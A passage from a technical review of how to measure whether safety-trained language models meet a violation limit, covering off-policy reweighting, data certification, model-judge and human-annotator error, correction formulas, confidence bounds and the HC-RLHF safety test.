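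Comparisons with online training also point to a mismatch between the training data and the policy's output as a problem for offline training. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compares DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Safe RLHF builds on. In a synthetic example, DPO is more susceptible to responses outside its data, and in experiments on a real preference dataset, it does better when the mismatch is smaller. A more recent review, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), agrees and advises against DPO when the data cover the possible answers poorly. It attributes PPO's advantage to fresh responses scored by a reward model that generalises beyond its data. A test after training also relies on an evaluator that can generalise in this way.

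### Estimating cost from stored responses

One way to avoid relying on the evaluator is to reuse the human labels on stored responses. If the reference policy wrote the stored responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the trained policy's expected cost is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i,y_i)\,c(x_i,y_i).$$

The estimate gives more weight to responses that training made more likely and less to those it made less likely. Averaged over many datasets, it equals the true value if the reference policy could have produced everything the trained policy writes.

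The estimate can vary widely because a few responses dominate it when the weights are unequal. $N$ responses then carry roughly as much information as $N/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ fresh ones. For text, $w$ is a product with one factor per token. Suppose $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is 1.05 for each token, which is about what results when training shifts a 50/50 choice between two words to 61/39. If the tokens are independent, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ for 100 tokens is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$, and the roughly 27,000 training entries in the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset would count as about 205. At 512 tokens, the length limit in C-DPO's evaluation, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is about 70 billion, and the whole dataset carries far less information than one fresh response.

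Real tokens are not independent. If training mainly changes whether an answer opens with a refusal, the later factors may stay close to 1 and keep the product manageable. But the calculation shows that even a small drift per token can ruin the method for long answers.

The failure can also be hard to notice. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million responses and the trained policy gives it half the time. The chance that 27,000 stored responses from the reference policy include that answer is under 3%. If they don't, neither the estimate nor an error bar calculated from the same data will reflect it.

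The weights also require the probability that the original source assigned to each response. This probability is unavailable for text written by people, and hard to reconstruct for a public dataset that mixes the output of several models.

Capping the weights is a common way to reduce the variation, but it biases the result. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a paper on choosing among finished policies, tested capped weights on seven simulated robot tasks with 20 policies each. Its estimator combined a learned prediction of each policy's return with a reweighted correction. In 23.6% of the 140 cases, the 10th percentile of the estimated scores was higher than that of the returns the policy achieved, so the estimate made the policy's worst results look better than they were.

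MoCAN's forecast of its own safety gain is also a reweighted estimate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is biased, but it matches the gains measured by the same cost model fairly well, which is some evidence that reweighting can work for moderate changes. The forecast could not detect harm in kinds of answer that the reference policy never produced in its 128 responses to each prompt.

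### What old labels leave undetermined

If the stored responses don't overlap with the new policy's responses, no method of analysis can determine how well the new policy performs. Shihab and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions. The old policy always takes the first action, which earns a reward of 0. The new policy always takes the second, which earns −1 in one world and +1 in another. Both worlds produce identical records, so any method that uses only the records must give the same verdict in both. If rewards are known to lie between −1 and +1, such a method can guarantee only that the new policy earns at least −1, which was already known.

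If a dataset contains only refusals and the language model trained on it always answers, the labels on the refusals can't determine whether the model's answers are harmful.

A new language model policy is easier to try out than a new robot policy. Running an untested robot takes time and may break something, but a tester can generate thousands of answers from a language model without showing them to users. Trustworthy labels for those answers are still scarce, and scoring the answers with a cost model adds none, because the scores are extrapolated from old labels. The extrapolation is better than the two-action example suggests, since a cost model starts from a language model trained on a wide range of text and may recognise a dangerous recipe that no annotator ever labelled. How well it does this has to be measured.

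In the theory behind Du and colleagues' PD-DPO, the current policy writes new responses in each round, and several people label each one as safe or unsafe. The error in the resulting cost estimate shrinks with the number of responses and labels, and involves no coverage term. But new human labels are expensive, so in their experiments Du and colleagues either fixed $\lambda$ in advance or estimated the cost with the unified cost model. Using the unified cost model makes the estimate depend on old labels again.

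There is some evidence on how evaluators handle new models' outputs. Shihab and colleagues had three model judges score answers from six general-purpose models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the combined verdict with the benchmarks' own failure labels. On 12.4% of answers, the judges' scores differed by more than 25 points out of 100. The error rate was 18.7% on those answers and 6.2% on the rest. Disagreement is a useful warning, but about 70% of errors were on answers where the judges broadly agreed. The benchmark labels are a limited standard, and the judges were general language models rather than cost models.

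The human evaluation of SafeDPO is more relevant to cost models. Annotators found a higher violation rate than the unified cost model did, though they judged fewer prompts. Even if the two rates had matched, the cost model could still have been inaccurate on the new responses, because missed violations and false alarms can cancel out.

Disagreement between evaluators can help decide which responses people should label when they can't label them all. About 248 of 2,000 new responses would have widely differing scores at the rate that Shihab and colleagues found. People could label all of these and a random 250 of the other 1,752. Each violation in the random sample would represent about seven among those 1,752. Labelling only the disputed responses would take about half the work but miss every error that the evaluators share.

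### Certifying the training data instead

A developer might instead check that the data are safe before training. Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested this idea on simulated robot tasks in *Certified Safety Curation*. Their method learns from comparisons which recorded runs look safer, keeps the highest-scoring runs, and uses 200 yes-or-no labels to check the selection. In the main setting, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the runs are unsafe. A policy then learns to imitate the selected runs, but Haroon and Fleming emphasise that the certificate covers the training set and not the policy.

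The policies were within their cost budgets on 12 of 15 tasks, although the method issued a certificate on only four. Imitating data of known composition also produced unsafe policies:

| Task | Unsafe runs in training data | Policy's mean cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 14.5% | 58.9 | 20 |
| Swimmer | 0% | 36.8 | 20 |
| PointButton2 | 0% | 32.9 | 25 |
| PointCircle2 | 0% | 44.2 | 25 |

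The Swimmer results varied so much between training runs that their 95% intervals include the budget, as does the interval for PointCircle2. PointButton2 is the clearest failure, with an interval of about 30 to 35. The imitating policy went over budget even though every run in its training data was within it. Haroon and Fleming attribute the failures to imperfect imitation and to training data runs that were only just within budget.

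Whether a policy stays within the limit on unsafe runs also depends on the training method. With a looser limit of 40%, simple imitation stayed within it on 22 of 24 selections, while a method that learns directly from preferences did so on 17. A certificate for the data can't be used to distinguish between the two resulting policies.

Control tasks differ from conversation because a robot's small mistakes can lead it into situations absent from the recorded runs. But SafeDPO reports a close parallel in language models, where a DPO baseline trained only on pairs with safe preferred responses still gave unsafe answers about half the time.

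Haroon and Fleming also tested the policies themselves. On 10 of the 15 tasks, an upper confidence bound on the mean cost was within budget in every training run. They call this "the stronger statement about one policy". Certifying the data has the advantage of requiring no policy and no risky trial runs. This matters a good deal for robots but much less for a language model, which can produce test answers safely and with little compute.

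### Different prompts

Even if every test response is labeled correctly, the second term of the gap remains. Suppose a policy gives unsafe answers to 2% of plainly worded requests and 30% of disguised ones. If 5% of the test prompts are disguised, the measured violation rate is 3.4%. If half of the prompts in deployment are disguised, the rate is 16%, even though the policy and the evaluator are the same.

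Reweighting works much better for prompts than for responses, because a tester can sort prompts into a few broad types instead of multiplying together a factor for every token. Anyone with the rate for each type can then recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of prompts. This assumes that the test includes a reasonable number of prompts of each type and that prompts within a type are similar in the test and in use.

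The choice of prompts can change a verdict. In the StepCOPS experiments, the policy with the best average score had a 10th-percentile score of 55.4 on toxicity prompts and 40.1 on safety prompts, with the same judges rating both. If the required minimum were 50, the policy would pass on the toxicity prompts and fail on the safety prompts. Shihab and colleagues gave five subjects equal weight and reported each one separately. Their certificate applies to scores on this fixed mixture, and they state that it does not extend to a different mix of prompts after release.

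The ranking of policies can also change with the prompts. Du and colleagues scored several policies with the v1.0 reward and cost models on two sets of prompts. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the third Safe RLHF model did better than PD-DPO, and P-SACPO did about equally well. On TruthfulQA, PD-DPO did better than both. These comparisons combine helpfulness with harmlessness, so they don't isolate safety, but a developer choosing between the policies could reach a different decision with each set.

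A new prompt type can increase both terms of the gap at once. If users begin to hide requests in code or another language, the policy may comply more often, and a cost model trained on plain English questions may fail to detect the harm. Reweighting the old results cannot correct for this, because the old test did not measure a rate for the new type. Attackers also look for prompts that work and reuse them, so the mix of prompts after release depends partly on the policy's weaknesses. A developer can sample recent prompts from actual use, label the policy's answers to them, and repeat the test when the mix changes.

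## How reliable are model judges and human reviewers?

A model judge is a general language model that rates responses according to written instructions. Unlike a cost model, it needs no training on a particular set of safety labels, so it avoids some of the errors those labels introduce. But its ratings depend on the wording of the instructions and on features of the response unrelated to harm. Human reviewers also work from instructions, and they disagree with each other. A tester can allow for these errors only after measuring how often each kind occurs.

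### What a judge receives and returns

For SafeDPO's main safety results, Kim and colleagues sent GPT-4 one question and one response at a time, with instructions that listed 14 kinds of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism. GPT-4 had to write a short explanation and then a score from 0 to 10, with safe responses above 5 and unsafe ones below 5. The instructions left a score of exactly 5 undefined, and Kim and colleagues counted it as unsafe.

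The scale mixes safety with helpfulness. Under the instructions, a response that avoids all 14 harms should also offer more helpful information. A bare refusal might therefore score 7 and a refusal with good advice might score 10. This has little effect on a violation rate, but it makes the average score hard to interpret as a measure of harm.

Other templates show the judge two responses to the same question and ask it to compare them. Kim and colleagues tried three templates for comparing the harmlessness of each trained model with that of the starting model. The second template comes from the Safe RLHF paper and the third from the paper that introduced MoCAN. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses.

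| Template | Responses shown | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF | DPO for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO's main template | One at a time | 48.76 / 48.14 / 3.10 | 45.98 / 46.75 / 7.28 | 17.34 / 42.72 / 39.94 |
| Safe RLHF's | Two | 89.99 / 7.70 / 2.31 | 84.85 / 6.80 / 8.34 | 33.59 / 24.58 / 41.83 |
| MoCAN's | Two | 87.50 / 10.38 / 2.12 | 68.75 / 19.38 / 11.88 | 27.62 / 49.62 / 22.75 |

SafeDPO wins more often when GPT-4 sees both responses, and almost all of the extra wins replace ties, probably because two safe answers rarely look equally good side by side. The template's wording also matters. The second and third templates both show pairs, but SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF in win rate is 5 points with one and 19 with the other. DPO trained on helpfulness loses to the starting model more often than it wins under the first two templates, but wins more often than it loses under the third.

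Safety also affected GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. One test question asked for the best scams to take people's money. The model trained for helpfulness listed eight, and GPT-4 gave the list 1 or 2 points, depending on the template. SafeDPO's answer, which advised against scams and suggested a side job, got 8 to 10. The main helpfulness template lists qualities such as accuracy, completeness and depth, and doesn't mention harm. To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues compared helpfulness only on questions that both models had answered safely, using GPT-5.1 as the judge instead. SafeDPO still beat Safe RLHF, by 60% to 40%.

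### Judges compared with human labels

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) is the broadest comparison of safety judges with people. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Five language models supplied 2,303 pairs of responses, and people chose the safer response in each pair. Eleven judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, then made the same choice, with "tie" as a third option.

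The judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs. Random guessing among three options would give about 33%. Agreement was highest on child abuse material, at up to 78%, and was below 60% for every judge on self-harm. Some of the disagreement may be unrelated to safety, because the annotators could choose the better-written response when two were equally safe, while the judges were told to call that a tie.

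Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested whether irrelevant changes affect the verdict. They added an apology and a refusal to the start of a response and asked model judges whether the original or the edited version was safer. The right answer is a tie, since both versions contain the same harmful text. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

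A more realistic test added the apology to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's. This raised the first model's win rate by up to 15 points. Changing the order of the two responses moved win rates by up to 29 points, with Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. Showing the judge one response at a time removes the order effect, but an apology can still affect the result. Safety training teaches models to apologise and refuse, so a judge biased towards apologies will tend to overrate the trained policy. All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less easily misled, but many published results for offline methods used GPT-4 as the judge.

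The two important properties of a judge for measuring a violation rate are its sensitivity, the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe responses it passes. Overall accuracy doesn't show them separately. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges, a classifier built to detect harmful completions and three small general models, with human majority labels on 596 responses. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, checks its judge on 500 responses, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checks one on 270. The last column of the table shows what each judge would flag if 5% of a policy's responses were unsafe and the judge's error rates stayed the same.

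| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 98% | 86% | 18% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future* | 87% | 87% | 17% |

Most of these figures are calculated from published results. The specificities for the first four judges come from their published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply 270 harmful and 326 harmless responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports false negatives (9.6%) and false positives (3.7%) as shares of all its 270 responses. The judge missed 26 of roughly 195 violations and wrongly flagged 10 of roughly 75 safe responses, so both error rates are about 13%.

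With a 5% limit, the same policy could look four times too dangerous or five times safer than it is. The mistakes also have different causes. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were responses that refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legitimate. The topic apparently caused that judge's errors, while apologetic wording affected the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested.

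Error rates measured on one kind of response may not hold for another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that developers usually validate judges on fixed test sets, where agreement with people is high, and then use them on responses to adversarial attacks. On 6,442 human-verified samples from such attacks, the judges averaged only slightly better than chance and overestimated how often attacks succeeded. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance. It has no human labels to compare with, but it also finds that judges often contradict each other on the same response.

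### Do several judges do better than one?

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got the most robust results from three models chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions. The jury agreed with people on 70% of pairs, no better than the best single judge, but irrelevant changes affected it much less. The jury still had some bias towards apologies and towards one position.

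Shihab and colleagues built the jury for StepCOPS from three model families. Each judge scores a response from 0 to 100, and the jury's score is the median minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so disagreement lowers the score. Measured against the benchmarks' own failure labels, the jury's "false-pass" rate was 5.3%. The rate was 8.7% to 11.0% for the individual judges, 6.6% for the plain median, and 3.9% for the lowest of the three scores.

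The audit's 5.3% false-pass rate could be the share of labelled failures that the jury passed, or the share of all responses that it wrongly passed. The second reading fits the audit's other figures better. The jury's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 87.4%, and its overall error rate works out at about 8%. If the jury had missed only 5.3% of failures, its specificity would be about 80%, and more than four-fifths of the responses would have to be failures to keep the overall error that low. That is implausible for policies with average scores around 80. Under the second reading, about a quarter of responses were failures and the jury missed roughly one in five of them, so a tester who took 5.3% as the miss rate would be relying on a much weaker jury than they thought.

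Shihab and colleagues also reworded responses without changing their meaning, which they checked with two other models. They counted a "flip" when the score moved by more than 20 points, whether or not the verdict changed. Paraphrasing a refusal had the largest effect, flipping up to 19.6% of a single judge's scores and 8.9% of the jury's. An apologetic opening flipped up to 17.2% and 6.8%, respectively. Like an ensemble of cost models, a jury still makes the mistakes that all its members share, and the penalty for disagreement doesn't catch them.

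A model judge can also change its votes when the same test is repeated, even with settings meant to make its output deterministic. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes between runs, and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. The changes mostly cancelled out, so win rates moved by less than one point.

### Correcting a violation rate for judge errors

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, a simple formula removes their effect on the violation rate. Let $v$ be the true violation rate and $f$ the share of responses that the judge flags. The judge flags unsafe responses at a rate equal to its sensitivity, Se, and safe ones at a rate of $1 - \mathrm{Sp}$, where Sp is its specificity:

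$$f = \mathrm{Se}\cdot v + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-v).$$

Collecting the terms in $v$ gives $f = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,v + 1 - \mathrm{Sp}$, and so

$$v = \frac{f + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

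Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of a policy's responses. The corrected estimate of the unsafe rate is $0.02/0.77$, or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 responses, about 260 are unsafe, and the judge flags 208 of them. It also flags 292 of the 9,740 safe ones, so more than half of the 500 flags are false alarms, even though the judge is right about 97% of safe responses.

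The correction is fragile here because it subtracts a false-alarm rate almost as large as the flagged rate. The corrected rate is zero if the specificity is 0.95, 1.3% if it is 0.96, and 3.8% if it is 0.98. Estimating a specificity of 0.97 to within about one percentage point takes human labels on around 1,100 safe responses. With that specificity, if the judge flags only 2% of responses, the formula returns −1.3%. This means the judge is too inaccurate to measure so low a rate, not that the true rate is zero.

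The denominator causes a separate problem because any error in the numerator is divided by it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls the denominator $J$, after a statistic that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. The HarmBench classifier has a $J$ of about 0.81, which increases errors by a fifth, while Qwen2.5-3B has a $J$ of about 0.05, which multiplies them by 19.

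The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the test responses as on the responses people used to check it. Fiedler shows this assumption failing for two models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, made it look 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The test used questions with known answers rather than safety judgements, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

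Something similar may have happened with SafeDPO. If the human labels were right and GPT-4 raised no false alarms, the two sets of violation rates imply that GPT-4 caught about 80% of the violations in the starting model's responses, 50% in Safe RLHF's and none in SafeDPO's. The violations that survive safety training may be subtler than the ones it removes, or an apologetic tone may have hidden them. But many of the violations people flagged in the safer policies' responses could be false alarms, and GPT-4 judged more questions than people did. Either way, a judge's sensitivity on the starting model's responses is a poor guide to its sensitivity on the trained policy's.

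### Combining many judge ratings with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge on every response and people on a random sample. One form of it, called PPI++, estimates the violation rate as

$$\hat v = h + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $h$ is the share of the sample that people label unsafe, $f_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of that sample the judge flags, and $f_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flags in the full set. (The weight $\lambda$ is unrelated to the safety weight in training.) If the judge flags a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably contains too few violations as well, so the formula raises the estimate. Because the same judge produces both flagged rates, its errors cancel on average.

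Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, while $\lambda = 1$ adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate. The best value of $\lambda$ is roughly $v(1-v)J/[f(1-f)]$, so a bad judge gets little weight. The table compares the methods for the judge in the example above, assuming 400 human labels on randomly chosen responses, a true rate of 2.6% and unlimited judge ratings. The last column gives the number of human labels needed for the same precision without a judge.

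| Method | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.80 points | 400 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 1.17 points | 185 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.92 points | 300 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ (0.41) | 0.66 points | 585 |

Using this judge with the simple correction is worse than not using it. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for a corrected judge to beat human labels alone. At a violation rate of 5%, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses needs to be about 96% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

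Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the correction to prediction-powered inference, because human labels often come from an older dataset with a different share of violations. That difference biases prediction-powered inference, but the correction still works if the judge's error rates haven't changed. Fiedler favours prediction-powered inference because the error rates do change from model to model. Fiedler's case is stronger for testing a particular policy, since the tester can have people label the policy's own responses instead of relying on old labels. Prediction-powered inference can still be inaccurate with fresh labels. In the biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

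*Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a pass-or-fail test for whether a model's unsafe rate is above a threshold when the labels come from an imperfect judge. Its safety experiment treats the human labels in the SafeRLHF dataset as correct.

Fiedler recommends that a paper giving a judge-based rate say whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which method. The paper should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the number of human labels used to estimate them, and the model that generated the labelled responses. When it compares two models, it should report how much $J$ differs between them. If $J$ is low or differs a lot, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than searching for a more favourable estimator. The GPT-4-judged violation rates for SafeDPO and competing methods are raw.

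### Human labels are measurements too

All these methods treat human labels as correct, so it matters who gave the labels and what they were told. Kim and colleagues paid annotators £9 an hour through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. The published instructions asked them to decide whether each answer was safe, but did not include the list of 14 harms that GPT-4 received. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, three trained annotators labelled each pair, using a detailed rubric with examples. Specialists from ActiveFence, an online safety company, labelled the child abuse material in teams of two and agreed on 97% of it.

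Agreement is often lower. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.692. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each expert marked about 72% of the responses unsafe, as the reconstructed counts suggest, they disagreed on about one response in eight. The model judge matched the human labels on 86.7% of responses, which is close to the experts' estimated rate of agreement with each other.

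Kappa is more useful than raw agreement when violations are rare. Two annotators who each flagged a random 5% of responses would agree on 90.5% of them and have a kappa of zero.

A majority vote reduces careless mistakes. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of responses independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But voting can't fix differences in how projects define a violation. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's guidelines exclude obvious jokes from toxicity and little-known falsehoods from misinformation, while another project might count both as unsafe. The two projects' violation rates could then differ even if every annotator followed the guidelines perfectly.

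SafeDPO's helpfulness results show how much the definition of helpfulness can matter. The study's annotators had to count only direct answers as helpful, so when a frustrated pet owner asked how to abuse an animal without getting caught, a suggestion to calm down was unhelpful. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, such answers are often labeled both safe and helpful. Under the annotators' definition, the starting model was the most helpful of the three they rated, whereas GPT-4 ranked it last of all the models, with 4.25 points out of 10 against SafeDPO's 8.14.

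Human review of a test this size can be cheap. If five annotators each labelled 600 responses, the number in the SafeDPO study, the work would take 50 hours in total at a minute per label and cost £450 at the Prolific rate. Labelling 2,000 responses five times each would cost £1,500. Specialists would charge more, and long or technical answers take longer to check. Some material is also distressing, which limits how much one person should label.

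The correction formula also applies to human annotators. Suppose they catch 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones. A labelled violation rate of 5.7%, like SafeDPO's, would correspond to a true rate of about 3.1%, and the policy would meet a 5% limit. We don't know whether SafeDPO's annotators wrongly flagged that many safe responses. Their individual labels would help answer this, since a flag from only one of the five annotators is more likely to be a mistake than a flag from all five.

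## How much testing is needed before saying the constraint holds?

Even a perfect evaluator scores only a sample of the responses a policy could give, so the result varies slightly from sample to sample. To allow for this, testers can calculate an upper confidence bound, which lies at or above the true figure in, say, 95% of repeated tests. The policy passes if the bound is within the limit. The number of responses needed depends mostly on how far inside the limit the policy is.

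### Bounds on a mean cost

For $n$ independent responses with average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% upper bound on the mean is about

$$\bar c + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The C-DPO policy that Liu and colleagues call optimal had an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, measured on five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. If all 10,000 responses are independent, the upper bound on the average cost is −0.31, and the policy meets its limit of zero. But responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the five responses to each prompt always had the same cost, the test would contain only 2,000 independent observations, the bound would be +0.03, and the policy would fail.

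The margin added to the average depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the costs of two responses to the same prompt, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1. With $k$ responses per prompt, the margin is $\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$ times what it would be if all the responses were independent. C-DPO passes at 95% confidence if $\rho$ is below about 0.86, which seems likely. At 99% confidence it passes only if $\rho$ is below about 0.31, which is much less certain. The published mean and standard deviation aren't enough to calculate $\rho$, but anyone with the individual scores can avoid estimating it by averaging the five costs for each prompt and treating the 2,000 averages as the sample.

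For a fixed number of responses, more prompts are better. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five responses to each of 2,000 prompts give as much information as about 3,300 independent responses, while one response to each of 10,000 prompts gives as much as 10,000.

Policies well inside the limit need far less testing. If C-DPO's true mean is −0.58, a test needs about 7,100 independent responses to give it a 90% chance of passing. The version trained with $\lambda = 1$ had a mean of −9.47 and a standard deviation of 12.41, so by the same formula it needs only 15. The normal approximation behind the formula is poor for a sample that small, but a few hundred responses would be plenty.

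### Bounds on a violation rate

If the true violation rate is $v$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent responses is $(1-v)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $v$ gives the upper bound after a test without failures:

$$v = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

GPT-4 flagged none of SafeDPO's 798 responses in the test by Kim and colleagues, but the rate at which it would flag the policy's responses could still be as high as 0.37%. If GPT-4 catches only half of the violations, the true violation rate could be twice that.

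The binomial distribution gives similar bounds when some responses fail. The unified cost model flagged 25 of the same 798 responses, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.0% to 4.6%. SafeDPO therefore meets a 5% limit as measured by this evaluator, and would still have met it with up to 29 flags.

The human evaluation has 1,000 labels, but they cover only 100 questions, with two responses per question and five labels per response. This makes it less conclusive than 1,000 independent labels would be. The annotators' 5.7% violation rate has an interval of about 4% to 7% if all the labels are independent, and roughly 2% to 12% if only the questions are. Both intervals include 5%, so the evaluation doesn't show whether SafeDPO meets a 5% limit or exceeds it.

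The next table gives the smallest number of independent responses that can show, at 95% confidence, that a violation rate is below a limit.

| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Accepting a policy only if a fixed sample shows no failures requires the fewest responses, but it rejects many good policies. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the strictest limit in the table, would produce no failures in 2,995 responses only 22% of the time. To give it a 90% chance of passing, the test would need about 25,500 responses and allow up to 17 failures. The tester has to fix the sample size and the allowed number of failures in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good enough will accept bad policies more often than the stated 5%.

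Ranking two models can take much less data, especially if both answer the same prompts. The unified cost model classified only Safe RLHF's response as unsafe on 72 of the 798 prompts, and only SafeDPO's as unsafe on nine. If the two trained models were equally safe, each of these 81 prompts would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance of a split at least this favourable to SafeDPO would be less than one in a trillion. So 798 prompts are ample for ranking these two models by this evaluator, but far too few to show that either has a violation rate below 0.1%.

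### The safety test in HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* includes an upper bound in its training procedure. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains policies online, but the test can also be used on offline-trained policies because it requires only a frozen policy and fresh samples. The user chooses a cost limit $\tau$ and a tolerated error probability $\delta$ (10% in the experiments). The procedure has five steps.

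1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set. One experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and kept 4,000 for the test.

2. Train a candidate on the training set under a constraint stricter than the real one. The average cost plus $K$ standard deviations must be at most $\tau$, where $K$ is larger for smaller training batches and smaller safety sets. With the published settings and a batch of 128 responses, $K$ would be about 0.5. The candidate then has to aim for a mean half a standard deviation below the limit, which makes it likely to pass later.

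3. Freeze the candidate, have it answer each prompt in the safety set, and score the answers with the cost model.

4. Calculate an upper bound from the $m$ scores. The main version uses Student's t-distribution:

$$U = \bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\, t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}.$$

The multiplier $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is close to the normal value for large samples (1.28 when $\delta$ is 10%) and larger for small ones.

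5. Return the candidate if $U \le \tau$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", after which the developer might go back to the starting model or collect more data.

The paper's appendix offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for step 4. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, the bound is

$$U = \bar c + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution within the range, but it is much wider than the bound based on the standard deviation. Suppose C-DPO's costs all lie between −40 and +40. Even if its 10,000 responses are independent, Hoeffding's 95% bound is +0.40, so the policy fails. The bound based on the standard deviation was −0.31.

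The t bound assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when severe harm is rare. For example, a policy might have a cost of −0.05 on 99.9% of responses and +60 on the rest. Its true mean cost is +0.01, just over a limit of zero. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no severe case. Every measured cost is then −0.05, so the standard deviation is zero and the policy passes. The real error probability is 37% instead of 10%. With 4,000 responses, it falls to about 9%.

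The error probability $\delta$ applies to the whole procedure, and "No Solution Found" counts as a safe outcome, so $\delta = 0.1$ does not mean that 90% of accepted policies are safe. If training always produced policies just over the limit, about 10% would pass, and all of those would be over the limit. A developer who trained ten such policies and tested each on new prompts would have about a 65% chance of accepting at least one. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of planned attempts keeps the overall error probability at 10% or less.

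### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

The paper tests the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model. Each run trained on 1,000 resampled examples with a cost limit of zero, and the paper then used a large held-out set to check whether the returned policy met that limit. No run returned an unsafe policy. The paper reports a failure rate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0, but 30 runs without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. This is just enough to support a claim of at most 10%, which requires at least 29 runs without a failure. The runs may also not be fully independent, because they resample the same data.

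All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. The stricter training constraint may have already made all the candidates safe. A more demanding experiment would run the test on candidates that are slightly over the limit and count how many pass.

Another experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B with five different limits, once for each limit and method.

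| Limit on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

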